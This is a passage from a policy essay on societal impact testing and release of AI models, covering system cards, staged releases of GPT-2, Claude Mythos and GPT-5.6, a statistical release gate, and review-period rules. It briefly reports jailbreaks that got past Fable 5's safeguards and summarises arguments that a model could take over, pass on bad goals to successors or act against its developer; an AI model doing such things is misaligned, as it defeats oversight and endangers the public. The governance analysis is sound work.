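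The study also measures reporting, not testing. A company that ran a good bias test and kept the results private would get the same 0 as a company that ran none, so the scores can't be used to tell the two apart. Lack of time could explain why a company didn't run a test, but it is a poor explanation for not publishing a finished result, since adding one to a system card takes very little work.

### Evaluations that come after release

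In Reuel and colleagues' data, about 69% of first-party evaluations (429) date from a model's release and 31% (191) came later. Reuel and colleagues report 87% at release, but that figure seems to include blank entries. It represents 1,302 entries, which is exactly 186 releases multiplied by seven categories, and only 429 of them contain anything.

Evaluations published after release tended to be fuller. If the overall first-party average of 0.77 covers both groups, the later ones must have averaged a little over 2. Part of the difference comes from selection, because a developer that publishes nothing after release is not counted as a zero in the later group. Reuel and colleagues call their observations preliminary because the sample is small.

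Extra time probably helped in some of these cases, but the delays were much longer than any review period under discussion. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its first fairness results appeared a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took six to eighteen months to appear. A 30-day wait before launch would have made little difference unless the companies were already working on those results.

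OpenAI published its test of political bias in GPT-5 in October 2025, about two months after launching the model. The test used 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. OpenAI could have run a test of that size before launch, and perhaps did, but writing the prompts and deciding how to score the answers could easily have taken months.

OpenAI's evaluation of bias in ChatGPT was detailed, but the company never defined "bias", according to Edwards (2025) in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. The evaluation focused on such things as whether ChatGPT expressed political opinions of its own or amplified the emotion in a user's political language. These are reasonable tests, but they reveal little about whether a model stereotypes people or treats groups unequally.

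### System cards from late 2026

The study's searches ended in October 2025, so its scores don't cover the newest models. Three system cards from September 2026 show that companies still do some base-level social impact testing in time for release. Together, the cards clearly include results in two of the seven categories, bias and sensitive content, though they don't all cover both equally. The companies may still have considered the other five.

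| Model | Bias and representational harms | Sensitive content | Related tests outside the seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | A standard bias benchmark | Harmful requests | Political even-handedness, user wellbeing |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Not assessed here | Harmful requests, self-harm, limits for users under 18 | Emotional reliance |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Bias tests compared with Opus 5 | Harmful requests, child safety | Political even-handedness, mental health, elections |

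A company that published its result on a standard bias benchmark would earn at least a 2 in the study, well above the average of 0.76 that companies received for bias at release. Publishing that result would improve on many older releases and roughly match what the best companies were already doing.

Anthropic mostly presents the social results for Opus 5.5 as comparisons with Opus 5. The two models did about equally well on child safety and mental health. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed about politics and scored slightly lower on election integrity, though by less than the margin of error. In longer conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on requests about surveillance and influence operations. Such comparisons are practical in a short testing window, but they can miss problems that both models share.

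OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and applied the limits for users under 18 more consistently. The difficult requests came from real use and from people deliberately trying to cause failures. Like the simulated conversations about emotional reliance, these tests cover only what the model writes.

None of the seven categories is specifically about emotional reliance, so a company that did excellent work on it could still get a low score from Reuel and colleagues. Their taxonomy dates from 2023, when fewer people used chatbots for companionship or advice, and newer system cards partly reflect a change in what companies worry about. Reputational risk could also explain that change, since harm to a young or distressed user brings a chatbot company some of the worst publicity it can get.

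The most recent Anthropic card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out with the models on 9 November 2026. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it has a section called "Safeguards and Harmlessness" after those on catastrophic risk and cybersecurity. The Opus 5.5 card reports its wellbeing and bias results under that heading, so the newer card probably contains similar tests.

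A system card can also change after release day. On 22 September, 19 days after launching Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluations wrongly. It also added an appendix about two smaller models. People who chose Astra for health advice before the correction may have relied on the wrong figures. Reuel and colleagues scored the latest version of each document they could find, so their study may credit to release day some details that developers added later.

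## Releasing a model in stages

A company that can't finish its studies before launch can still limit who gets the model first. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to larger and larger groups and leaves time between steps to study what happens. This should suit societal impact work, because the early groups are real users, and tests of a checkpoint don't involve any. So far, though, companies have used stages mostly to prevent misuse, especially cyberattacks.

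### Gates and timetables

A full plan for a staged release settles these points before anyone gets access:

- who joins each group, and who picks them
- what the developer measures while the group uses the model
- how long the stage lasts
- what result opens the gate, meaning the condition that must hold before the next group gets the model
- what result sends the model back for more work, or back to a smaller group

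The last two are the easiest to leave out. Without them, the developer moves to the next stage when the time is up, whatever it has learned. Suppose a company gives a chatbot to 1,000 people for a month and finds that they sleep less. Unless it set a limit on lost sleep in advance, it has to decide just days before the launch whether the finding matters. OpenAI was in much the same position in April 2025, when some testers felt that its GPT-4o update was slightly off.

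A timetable has some value because it gives other people time to prepare, and the developer may notice a problem that it never planned to measure. A gate covers only what the developer measures, and a company in a hurry can choose a condition that is easy to meet. But if the company publishes the condition in advance, outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes staged release as taking place over "a predetermined amount of time". The time is for reducing risks, for example by watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. There is no standard length for this period, but Solaiman writes that substantial research on social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

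### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, in February 2019. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

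| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The first announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector for GPT-2's text |

Anyone could download each version, so each stage brought a larger model rather than giving more people access. OpenAI hoped to learn from the smaller versions what to do with the larger ones. It could not take a version back once people had copied it.

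Four outside groups studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners. OpenAI gave partners the model under a legal agreement, let them use the larger versions through a secure interface, or did both. The agreements took extensive negotiation.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed fake news stories that GPT-2 had written. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two largest versions, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, was around 75%, similar to that for real New York Times articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million.

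The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model learned the ideologies fairly quickly, and an existing detector became much worse at recognising its text. A team at the University of Texas at Austin was also studying how fine-tuning affects detection, and one at the University of Oregon was developing tests for bias.

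In its own research, OpenAI found that GPT-2 associated the word "criminal" with men, but found no statistically significant differences in gender, race or religious bias between the two largest versions. It also watched online forums, where it saw some talk of misuse but little sign that the people talking could carry it out.

A result like the Cornell follow-up's could reasonably justify the next release. It found that the largest version would make fake news only a little more believable than the 774-million version, which was already public. Results from small versions can mislead, however. A simple detector recognised the smallest version's text 88% of the time but the largest version's only 74%, so a study of the smallest alone would have made detection look easier than it was. OpenAI's later and better detector reached about 95% on the largest.

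OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a gate in the strict sense. Solaiman and colleagues give reasons for the company's growing confidence, such as minimal evidence of misuse, rather than a threshold set beforehand. OpenAI waited for some of the evidence but released the largest version while the Oregon team was still developing its bias tests. The company's report acknowledges that it was difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication.

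Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar fake-news generator called GROVER, argued that large generators should be released rather than held back, because they are good at detecting their own output. OpenAI answered that release also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect. Its stronger argument came from its experiments, in which RoBERTa, a different kind of model, made a better detector than a version of GPT-2 of the same size. Defenders therefore needed GPT-2 itself less than they needed samples of its writing, which had been available to them since May.

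Two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made a more practical objection. They published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that others could do it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to researchers. OpenAI accepted that it could not stop determined people from copying the model. The delay still left about six months before a public copy appeared, which was long enough for the first Cornell study but would not have been long enough to watch society adapt to machine-written text, which OpenAI also hoped the delay would help with.

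### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman later placed staged release on a gradient of six options, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Option | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
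| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with further training | GPT-3, at first |
| Downloadable | The model's weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

More open releases make outside research easier and leave the developer with less power, but they also make misuse harder to control. The developer separately chooses whether to give access to everyone or only to approved users. Restricting access deters some people, although Solaiman notes that approved users can share passwords or pass on the files.

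Staged release differs from the other options in the table because it moves a model through them in sequence. The order matters for the last point in the plan, sending a model back, because a developer can switch off a hosted model in an hour but can't recall copies people have downloaded. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and release the weights afterwards. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared, which ended the first stage early.

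Different studies also need different kinds of access. Ordinary people can take part in a trial through a hosted app, while a benchmark runs most easily through an API. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues needed a downloadable model because they altered its internal activations.

### Claude Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar models. It said it hoped to offer models of this level to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

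That is a gate, because the release depended on a condition rather than a date. But the condition had no numerical threshold, and only Anthropic could say when it had been met. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the necessary safeguards. One week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were robust enough.

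The two statements could both be true, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. It also had evidence that its safeguards worked, because outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. But without a published threshold, nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had met its original standard or the standard had changed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone, in under three months, from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

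The public also got a different model from the one the partners had been using. Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview, and its filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Project Glasswing's members got the same new model, under the name Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. The partners' two months with the preview could therefore show what models of this class can do, but not how people would behave when using Fable 5.

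Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, having learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

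Nobody had agreed in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify suspending access to a model. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying such a standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The company still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It has since started drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and find. If companies and governments agreed on a cut-off score, they would have a rule for when to send a model back.

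Anthropic has never released the version with fewer restrictions to the public. On 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available but gave Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the November models and lists programmes where security teams and life scientists can apply for access.

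Security teams given early access to a model can find software flaws, but their use reveals little about whether teenagers will come to rely on a chatbot. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, to cover a wider range of uses. Having the board choose would also help auditors, who may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering findings. The board would help societal research only if it were told to include schools and ordinary users, and even then it couldn't anticipate every use.

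Early access also gives insiders an advantage. A bank in Project Glasswing could search its software for flaws with a model that its competitors couldn't get. Anthropic can reply that the purpose was to help defenders first, and that fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits. A bank outside the project still couldn't search its own software with the model, but that loss seems smaller than the harm from giving attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

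Other developers limit how long such an advantage can last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If one of them publishes the weights, anyone can remove any safeguards the model has. This is a good argument against holding a model back for years, but a five-week stage, long enough for the well-prepared trial described earlier, would end long before rivals had comparable models.

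### GPT-5.6

At the US government's request, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. It gave a small group of trusted partners access through the API and its coding tool, Codex, and told the government who they were. Earlier that month, the president had signed an executive order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

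OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. It promised wider access "in the coming weeks" but did not say what results would allow or prevent it. According to McNeal, Altman told staff that the company hoped to release the model publicly if the preview went well. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) dates general availability to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

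Noqta, a technology site, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the preview to test cybersecurity, biological safeguards, destructive actions and disallowed content, among other things. On the public evidence, the preview had a timetable, and the government could presumably have objected to the release. Neither the government nor OpenAI said what would have prompted an objection.

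OpenAI went along with the arrangement but objected that government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but its point about defenders is fair, since a small company's security staff also need the tools and are unlikely to be on a list of trusted partners.

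Some of OpenAI's own tests examined effects on users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) includes simulated conversations about emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. It also describes a "deployment simulation", in which OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply to past ChatGPT conversations. The company forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%, while disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It judged that the increase still met its safety bar.

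This method partly avoids the problem of unrepresentative early users, because the conversations come from ordinary people who let OpenAI use their data, and nobody needs early access. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.2. But a rewritten reply, like a simulated conversation, shows the model's behaviour and not its effect on the user.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't make any of these results a condition for ending the preview, and Anthropic's condition for Mythos concerned misuse. GPT-2's release came closest to depending on societal effects, because Cornell's research on belief in fake news and OpenAI's tests for bias contributed to the decision. None of the three releases had a published threshold for an effect on society.

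### A gate for emotional dependence

Such a gate is possible for effects on individuals. The example below has invented numbers, and no company is known to use it.

- **Group:** 800 adult volunteers from among a chatbot's ordinary subscribers. Half get the new model, chosen at random, and half keep the current one.
- **Measure:** a questionnaire about emotional dependence.
- **Duration:** four weeks of use.
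- **Threshold:** an increase of 0.2 standard deviations, which would move the average user to about the 58th percentile.
- **If the gate stays shut:** the company changes the model and repeats the test with new volunteers.

The two groups will differ a little by chance. With 400 people in each, the standard error of the difference, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is √(2/400), or about 0.07 standard deviations. The company has to choose a rule for handling this uncertainty, and two are obvious.

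Under a "proof of harm" rule, the gate opens unless the new model's users show a statistically significant increase in dependence, meaning a measured increase above 1.96 × 0.07, or about 0.14. Under a "proof of safety" rule, the gate opens only if the results rule out an increase of 0.2 with 95% confidence, meaning the measured increase is below 0.2 − 1.645 × 0.07, or about 0.08.

| True increase in dependence | Chance the gate opens, proof of harm | Chance the gate opens, proof of safety |
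|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 5% |

The first rule misses a real effect of 0.2 about one time in five, and the second one time in twenty. But the second rule holds back a harmless model 12% of the time. Both rules often let through a model with an effect of 0.1, and catching an effect that small reliably would take several times as many volunteers.

A shorter stage is more likely to miss an effect. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the effect of emotional conversations on reliance after one week was only 70% of its size after four weeks. If dependence on the new model built up at the same rate, a true four-week effect of 0.2 would be 0.14 after one week. The first rule would then miss it about half the time, and the second 21% of the time.

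Repeated testing causes a similar problem. Suppose a model has a true effect of 0.2, and the company makes three ineffective fixes and tests the model after each one. The model has a 47% chance of passing at least one of those tests under the first rule and a 14% chance under the second. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence after each failure.

GPT-5.6's 13-day preview was too short for a societal impact assessment. The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would have been long enough, but the people with access were not the right ones to do the assessment.

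Even a perfect version of the test would miss effects that appear only with mass adoption. A later stage could open the model to some school districts or regions before others, so that researchers could compare places with and without it. They couldn't make that comparison if the model launched worldwide on a single day. Regional stages would still miss slow effects on jobs, and because firms compete across borders, the model would also affect places that didn't have it yet. A release gate could give researchers, at most, early evidence of effects like these.

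### The case against delaying public access

Releasing a model in stages also keeps the public from learning what the newest models can do. The mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It is mainly about the catastrophic risks of AI systems taking over or a few people using them to seize power.

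The argument starts with a company using its newest model internally, before any public release, to help build a more capable one. If the internal model has bad goals or serves only a few people, it can pass on those goals or that loyalty to its successor. By the time a successor that could take over is ready for release, it will probably be too late to stop it, so a check before public release comes at the wrong point. While that check delays release, the gap grows between the models insiders have and those everyone else knows about. Public access would let more people see the danger and let outside researchers study the models.

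The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. But it argues that the effect is unclear over the medium term and likely bad in the long term, because society would be less prepared for the next jump in abilities. It says the biggest drawback of public release is plausibly that rivals' AI research would speed up. The author still thinks Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, but adds that this view could easily change.

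The point about internal use seems right, and it also applies to some societal effects. A gate for chatbot users doesn't help AI company staff whose jobs change months earlier. The claim that public access leads to a better response is less certain. The essay illustrates it with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which secrecy contributes to disaster, but a scenario can't show how governments or voters would react.

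A company can also tell the public about a model without giving everyone access, as Anthropic did when it published a system card for Mythos Preview and a detailed account of how the model finds software flaws. But the essay argues that full release is valuable for learning what a model can do, and that giving access to only a few partners misses most of the benefit. This objection is stronger against Project Glasswing than against the dependence gate, whose early users would be ordinary subscribers. If the company let them talk freely about the model, the public would hear about it within days.

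## Minimum review periods in codes, laws and proposals

A company that releases a model in stages still chooses how long each stage lasts, unless a rule sets a minimum time for review. The table compares six existing instruments: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a standard called AEF-1 that evaluators wrote for their own work, a US executive order, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. None requires a developer to wait a set number of days before launching a model to the public, and nearly all focus on security or catastrophic risk.

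| Instrument | Length of review | Clock | Reviewer | Risks covered | Binding? | If there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days, given as an example | No fixed start; assessment must finish before launch | The developer and, usually, outside evaluators | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies | Signing is optional, but the law behind the code is binding | The developer must hold back or restrict the model, fix it and reassess it |
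| AEF-1 | No number of days | None | Outside evaluators | Whatever they are testing | No | Evaluators can report it |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Ends when other trusted partners get the model | The federal government | Cyberattack abilities | No | Nothing specified |
| California's SB 53 | None | Report due by launch | The developer | Catastrophic risks | Yes | The developer must follow its own published framework |
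| New York's RAISE Act | None | Incident reports due within 72 hours | The developer | Catastrophic risks | Yes, from 2027 | The developer must report serious incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No wait attached to its audits | Audits begin in 2028 | Independent auditors | Compliance | Yes | The developer publishes a summary of the audit |

### The EU's 20 business days

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the law but doesn't conclusively prove it.

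An appendix to the code requires developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives 20 business days or more as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Because this figure is an example, a developer could argue that a shorter period was enough for a simple test, or an evaluator that a new or slow method needs longer.

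The 20 days also needn't all be spent with the model, because designing the tests counts. An evaluator could spend ten business days preparing and then ten using the model, up to launch, which would make 20 business days of work but only 14 calendar days of testing. Charnock and colleagues treat the period as time with access to the model, which is a natural reading, but the wording is ambiguous.

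The same standard of adequate time applies to the developer's own staff and to independent outsiders. The code normally requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which means, among other things, that its benchmark scores are no higher or only negligibly higher. A developer can also skip it after searching early and finding nobody qualified. The code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days, which is longer than many evaluators have had with a model.

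The code imposes the strictest consequences of the six instruments. If a developer concludes that a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

The regulator gets no time to review the results before launch. A developer must send its report on a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, by the day it puts the model on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer supplies an interim version immediately. Developers must settle their general safety framework at least two weeks before a launch, but that document describes the company's procedures, not how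 a particular model performed.

The Commission's powers are therefore most useful after a release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Draft rules would let it inspect a model's weights and the systems that run the model, and give it every level of access the company's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this because sending a model questions and reading its answers can't reveal some systemic risks.

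### The case for 20 days

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should get 20 business days to test for dangerous capabilities. With more time to build and repeat tests, evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one the model doesn't have. Developers should welcome fewer false alarms, since a false alarm could needlessly delay a launch. Governments and customers also have more reason to trust a safety claim when an independent group has had time to check it properly.

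A longer review mostly burdens the developer. Its staff have to support and supervise the evaluators for more time, and the launch may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the work by using standard terms, so that companies don't negotiate each evaluation from scratch, and by appointing one person to deal with the evaluators.

They also point out that a company can partly make up for a short review period by giving evaluators deeper access. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives a particular one-word answer, and the true figure is 10%. Asking 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. If the company shares the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, the evaluator can get the figure from a single request.

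Deeper access helps much less with studies of people, because log-probabilities can't shorten a trial in which volunteers use a chatbot for four weeks. It also creates more work, and evaluators with only a few days may not have time to use the extra information.

The paper gives good reasons to prefer four weeks to one, but not to choose 20 days over 15 or 30. It takes the number from the EU code and doesn't measure how much more evaluators find in the fourth week. It also assumes that the evaluation team stays the same size, so a longer period always means more hours of expert work. A larger team could do some of that work in less time, although new tests would still need debugging before anyone could rely on them.

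Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each giving evaluators at least 20 business days. The highest level gives them longer, because they would need the time to experiment with a model's internal workings. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

### A standard for evaluators

AEF-1, in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the December 2025 version. The conditions include enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. Charnock and colleagues add that the standard recommends access to relevant system prompts, training details,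 the company's own test results and known weaknesses.

*Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio applies the standard, which it helped to write. The document sets no minimum number of days. Instead, SecureBio's public reports disclose how long it had access and how any shortage of access or time probably affected its judgement of the risk. SecureBio also keeps control of its methods and conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unfavourable.

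Unlike a fixed minimum, a disclosure rule works for any kind of study, though it can't give evaluators more time. A group that needed five weeks to study emotional dependence and got one could say so, and readers would know how much to trust the result. The EU code requires developers to tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave evaluators, but the public is entitled only to a summary of the report, which needn't include the number of days evaluators had. Requiring developers to publish that number would add almost no work for them.

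### The US executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It requires several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyberattack abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order also requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to those models.

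The order refers to government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". News reports differ on this point, and The Next Web described a review before public release. The government helps choose the partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public launch comes later, and the order doesn't specify how much later. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March and used the full 30 days could release the model to its partners on 31 March and to the public later that day or in June.

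The phrase "up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a model for two days would still be within the framework. A developer could also give no access, because taking part is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review. According to BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. The Next Web called the 90-day review mandatory, but BGR Group and IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describe it as voluntary. If they are right, the change shortened the review without reducing the government's power.

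Sean Cooksey of BGR Group, a former counsel to the vice president, thought the signed order was otherwise much the same as the draft, and noted that the industry still feared voluntary review would become compulsory. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but emphasises the institutions it builds, including the classified tests and a government-run review period.

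The fear was reasonable because the government has other powers. Later that month, it used export controls against Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that knows the government can do this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the framework. Critics have complained that the framework is secret, and the order made some secrecy likely by classifying the tests and protecting the access with nondisclosure requirements. The government has good reasons not to publish a detailed test of cyberattack skills, but publishing the length of a review wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government had a model for 30 days or a few hours.

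### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they release it, but sets no minimum review period. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply with a one-day outside evaluation, or none, as long as it reported this accurately.

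The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This definition excludes nearly everything in a societal impact assessment. For example, if a chatbot made ten million people slightly lonelier, the total harm could be very large, but the definition wouldn't cover it because the harm didn't come from a single incident.

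New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. That deadline could help the state respond to harm, but it applies only after an incident.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits don't test new models, and a company doesn't have to wait for one before each launch.

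AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, supported the bill. Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, launched AVERI in January 2026. According to its founding framework, a credible audit depends on deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. An auditor with that access could check how long evaluators had with a model, which would be useful where a company has promised them a minimum review period. SB 315's audit requirement doesn't itself set a minimum.

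### The Hassabis and Wang proposals

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that frontier models undergo review up to 30 days before release. The executive order has the same time limit, but the review Hassabis proposed would come before the release itself. If "up to" means the same as it does in the order, a short review would satisfy the proposal.

A compulsory wait would help companies that want to test a model but fear that a rival will launch first if they wait voluntarily. Suppose every developer in the release game described earlier has to wait for a period *d* after finishing a model. The delay multiplies every payoff by the same factor, e^(−rd), whoever finishes first, so the best times to finish don't change. Developers would rush to finish as much as before, but reviewers would have a review period that no developer could skip.

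Anna Wang's November 2026 proposal calls for a fixed wait before internal deployment, starting at 10 days, with some exceptions. Most review periods come later, which is too late to deal with risks from a company's own use of a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that staff could misuse a model, that the model could act against the company's wishes, and that thieves could steal its weights even if nobody was using it. METR recommends testing earlier and forecasting a model's abilities before training. *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise objects to delays that apply only to the public.

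The hardest part of such a rule is defining when the review period starts. A public launch has a date, but a developer saves checkpoints throughout training and may never declare one of them finished. The developer also has to run the model to test it, so the rule would need to separate testing from ordinary use, even though an engineer who asks the model to fix real software could be doing both.

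Updates also complicate a minimum review period. SecureBio received new versions of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days after it first got access, so a ten-day wait starting at first access would have ended the day before they arrived. If every update restarted the wait, a company that changed its model weekly could never begin using it. A sensible compromise might be to restart the wait only when an update could affect the risks under review, but someone would have to judge which updates those are.

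Ten days is long enough to run benchmarks, do some red teaming and perhaps decide that the company's staff shouldn't use the model yet. It would add little to the study of societal effects, because a model has no ordinary users before internal deployment. It might even reduce the time for such studies, if a company kept its launch date and took the ten days from outsiders' access period.

### Room for societal effects in the EU code

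The EU code is the only one of the six instruments with a list of risks that clearly extends to society in general. Developers must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. These examples overlap with much of the taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues, including several effects that testers usually ignore.

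However, a risk must meet three criteria to count as systemic. It must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that companies build on a model. Emotional dependence on a popular chatbot could meet the second and third criteria quite easily, since the impact can come from effects on public health and increases with the number of users.

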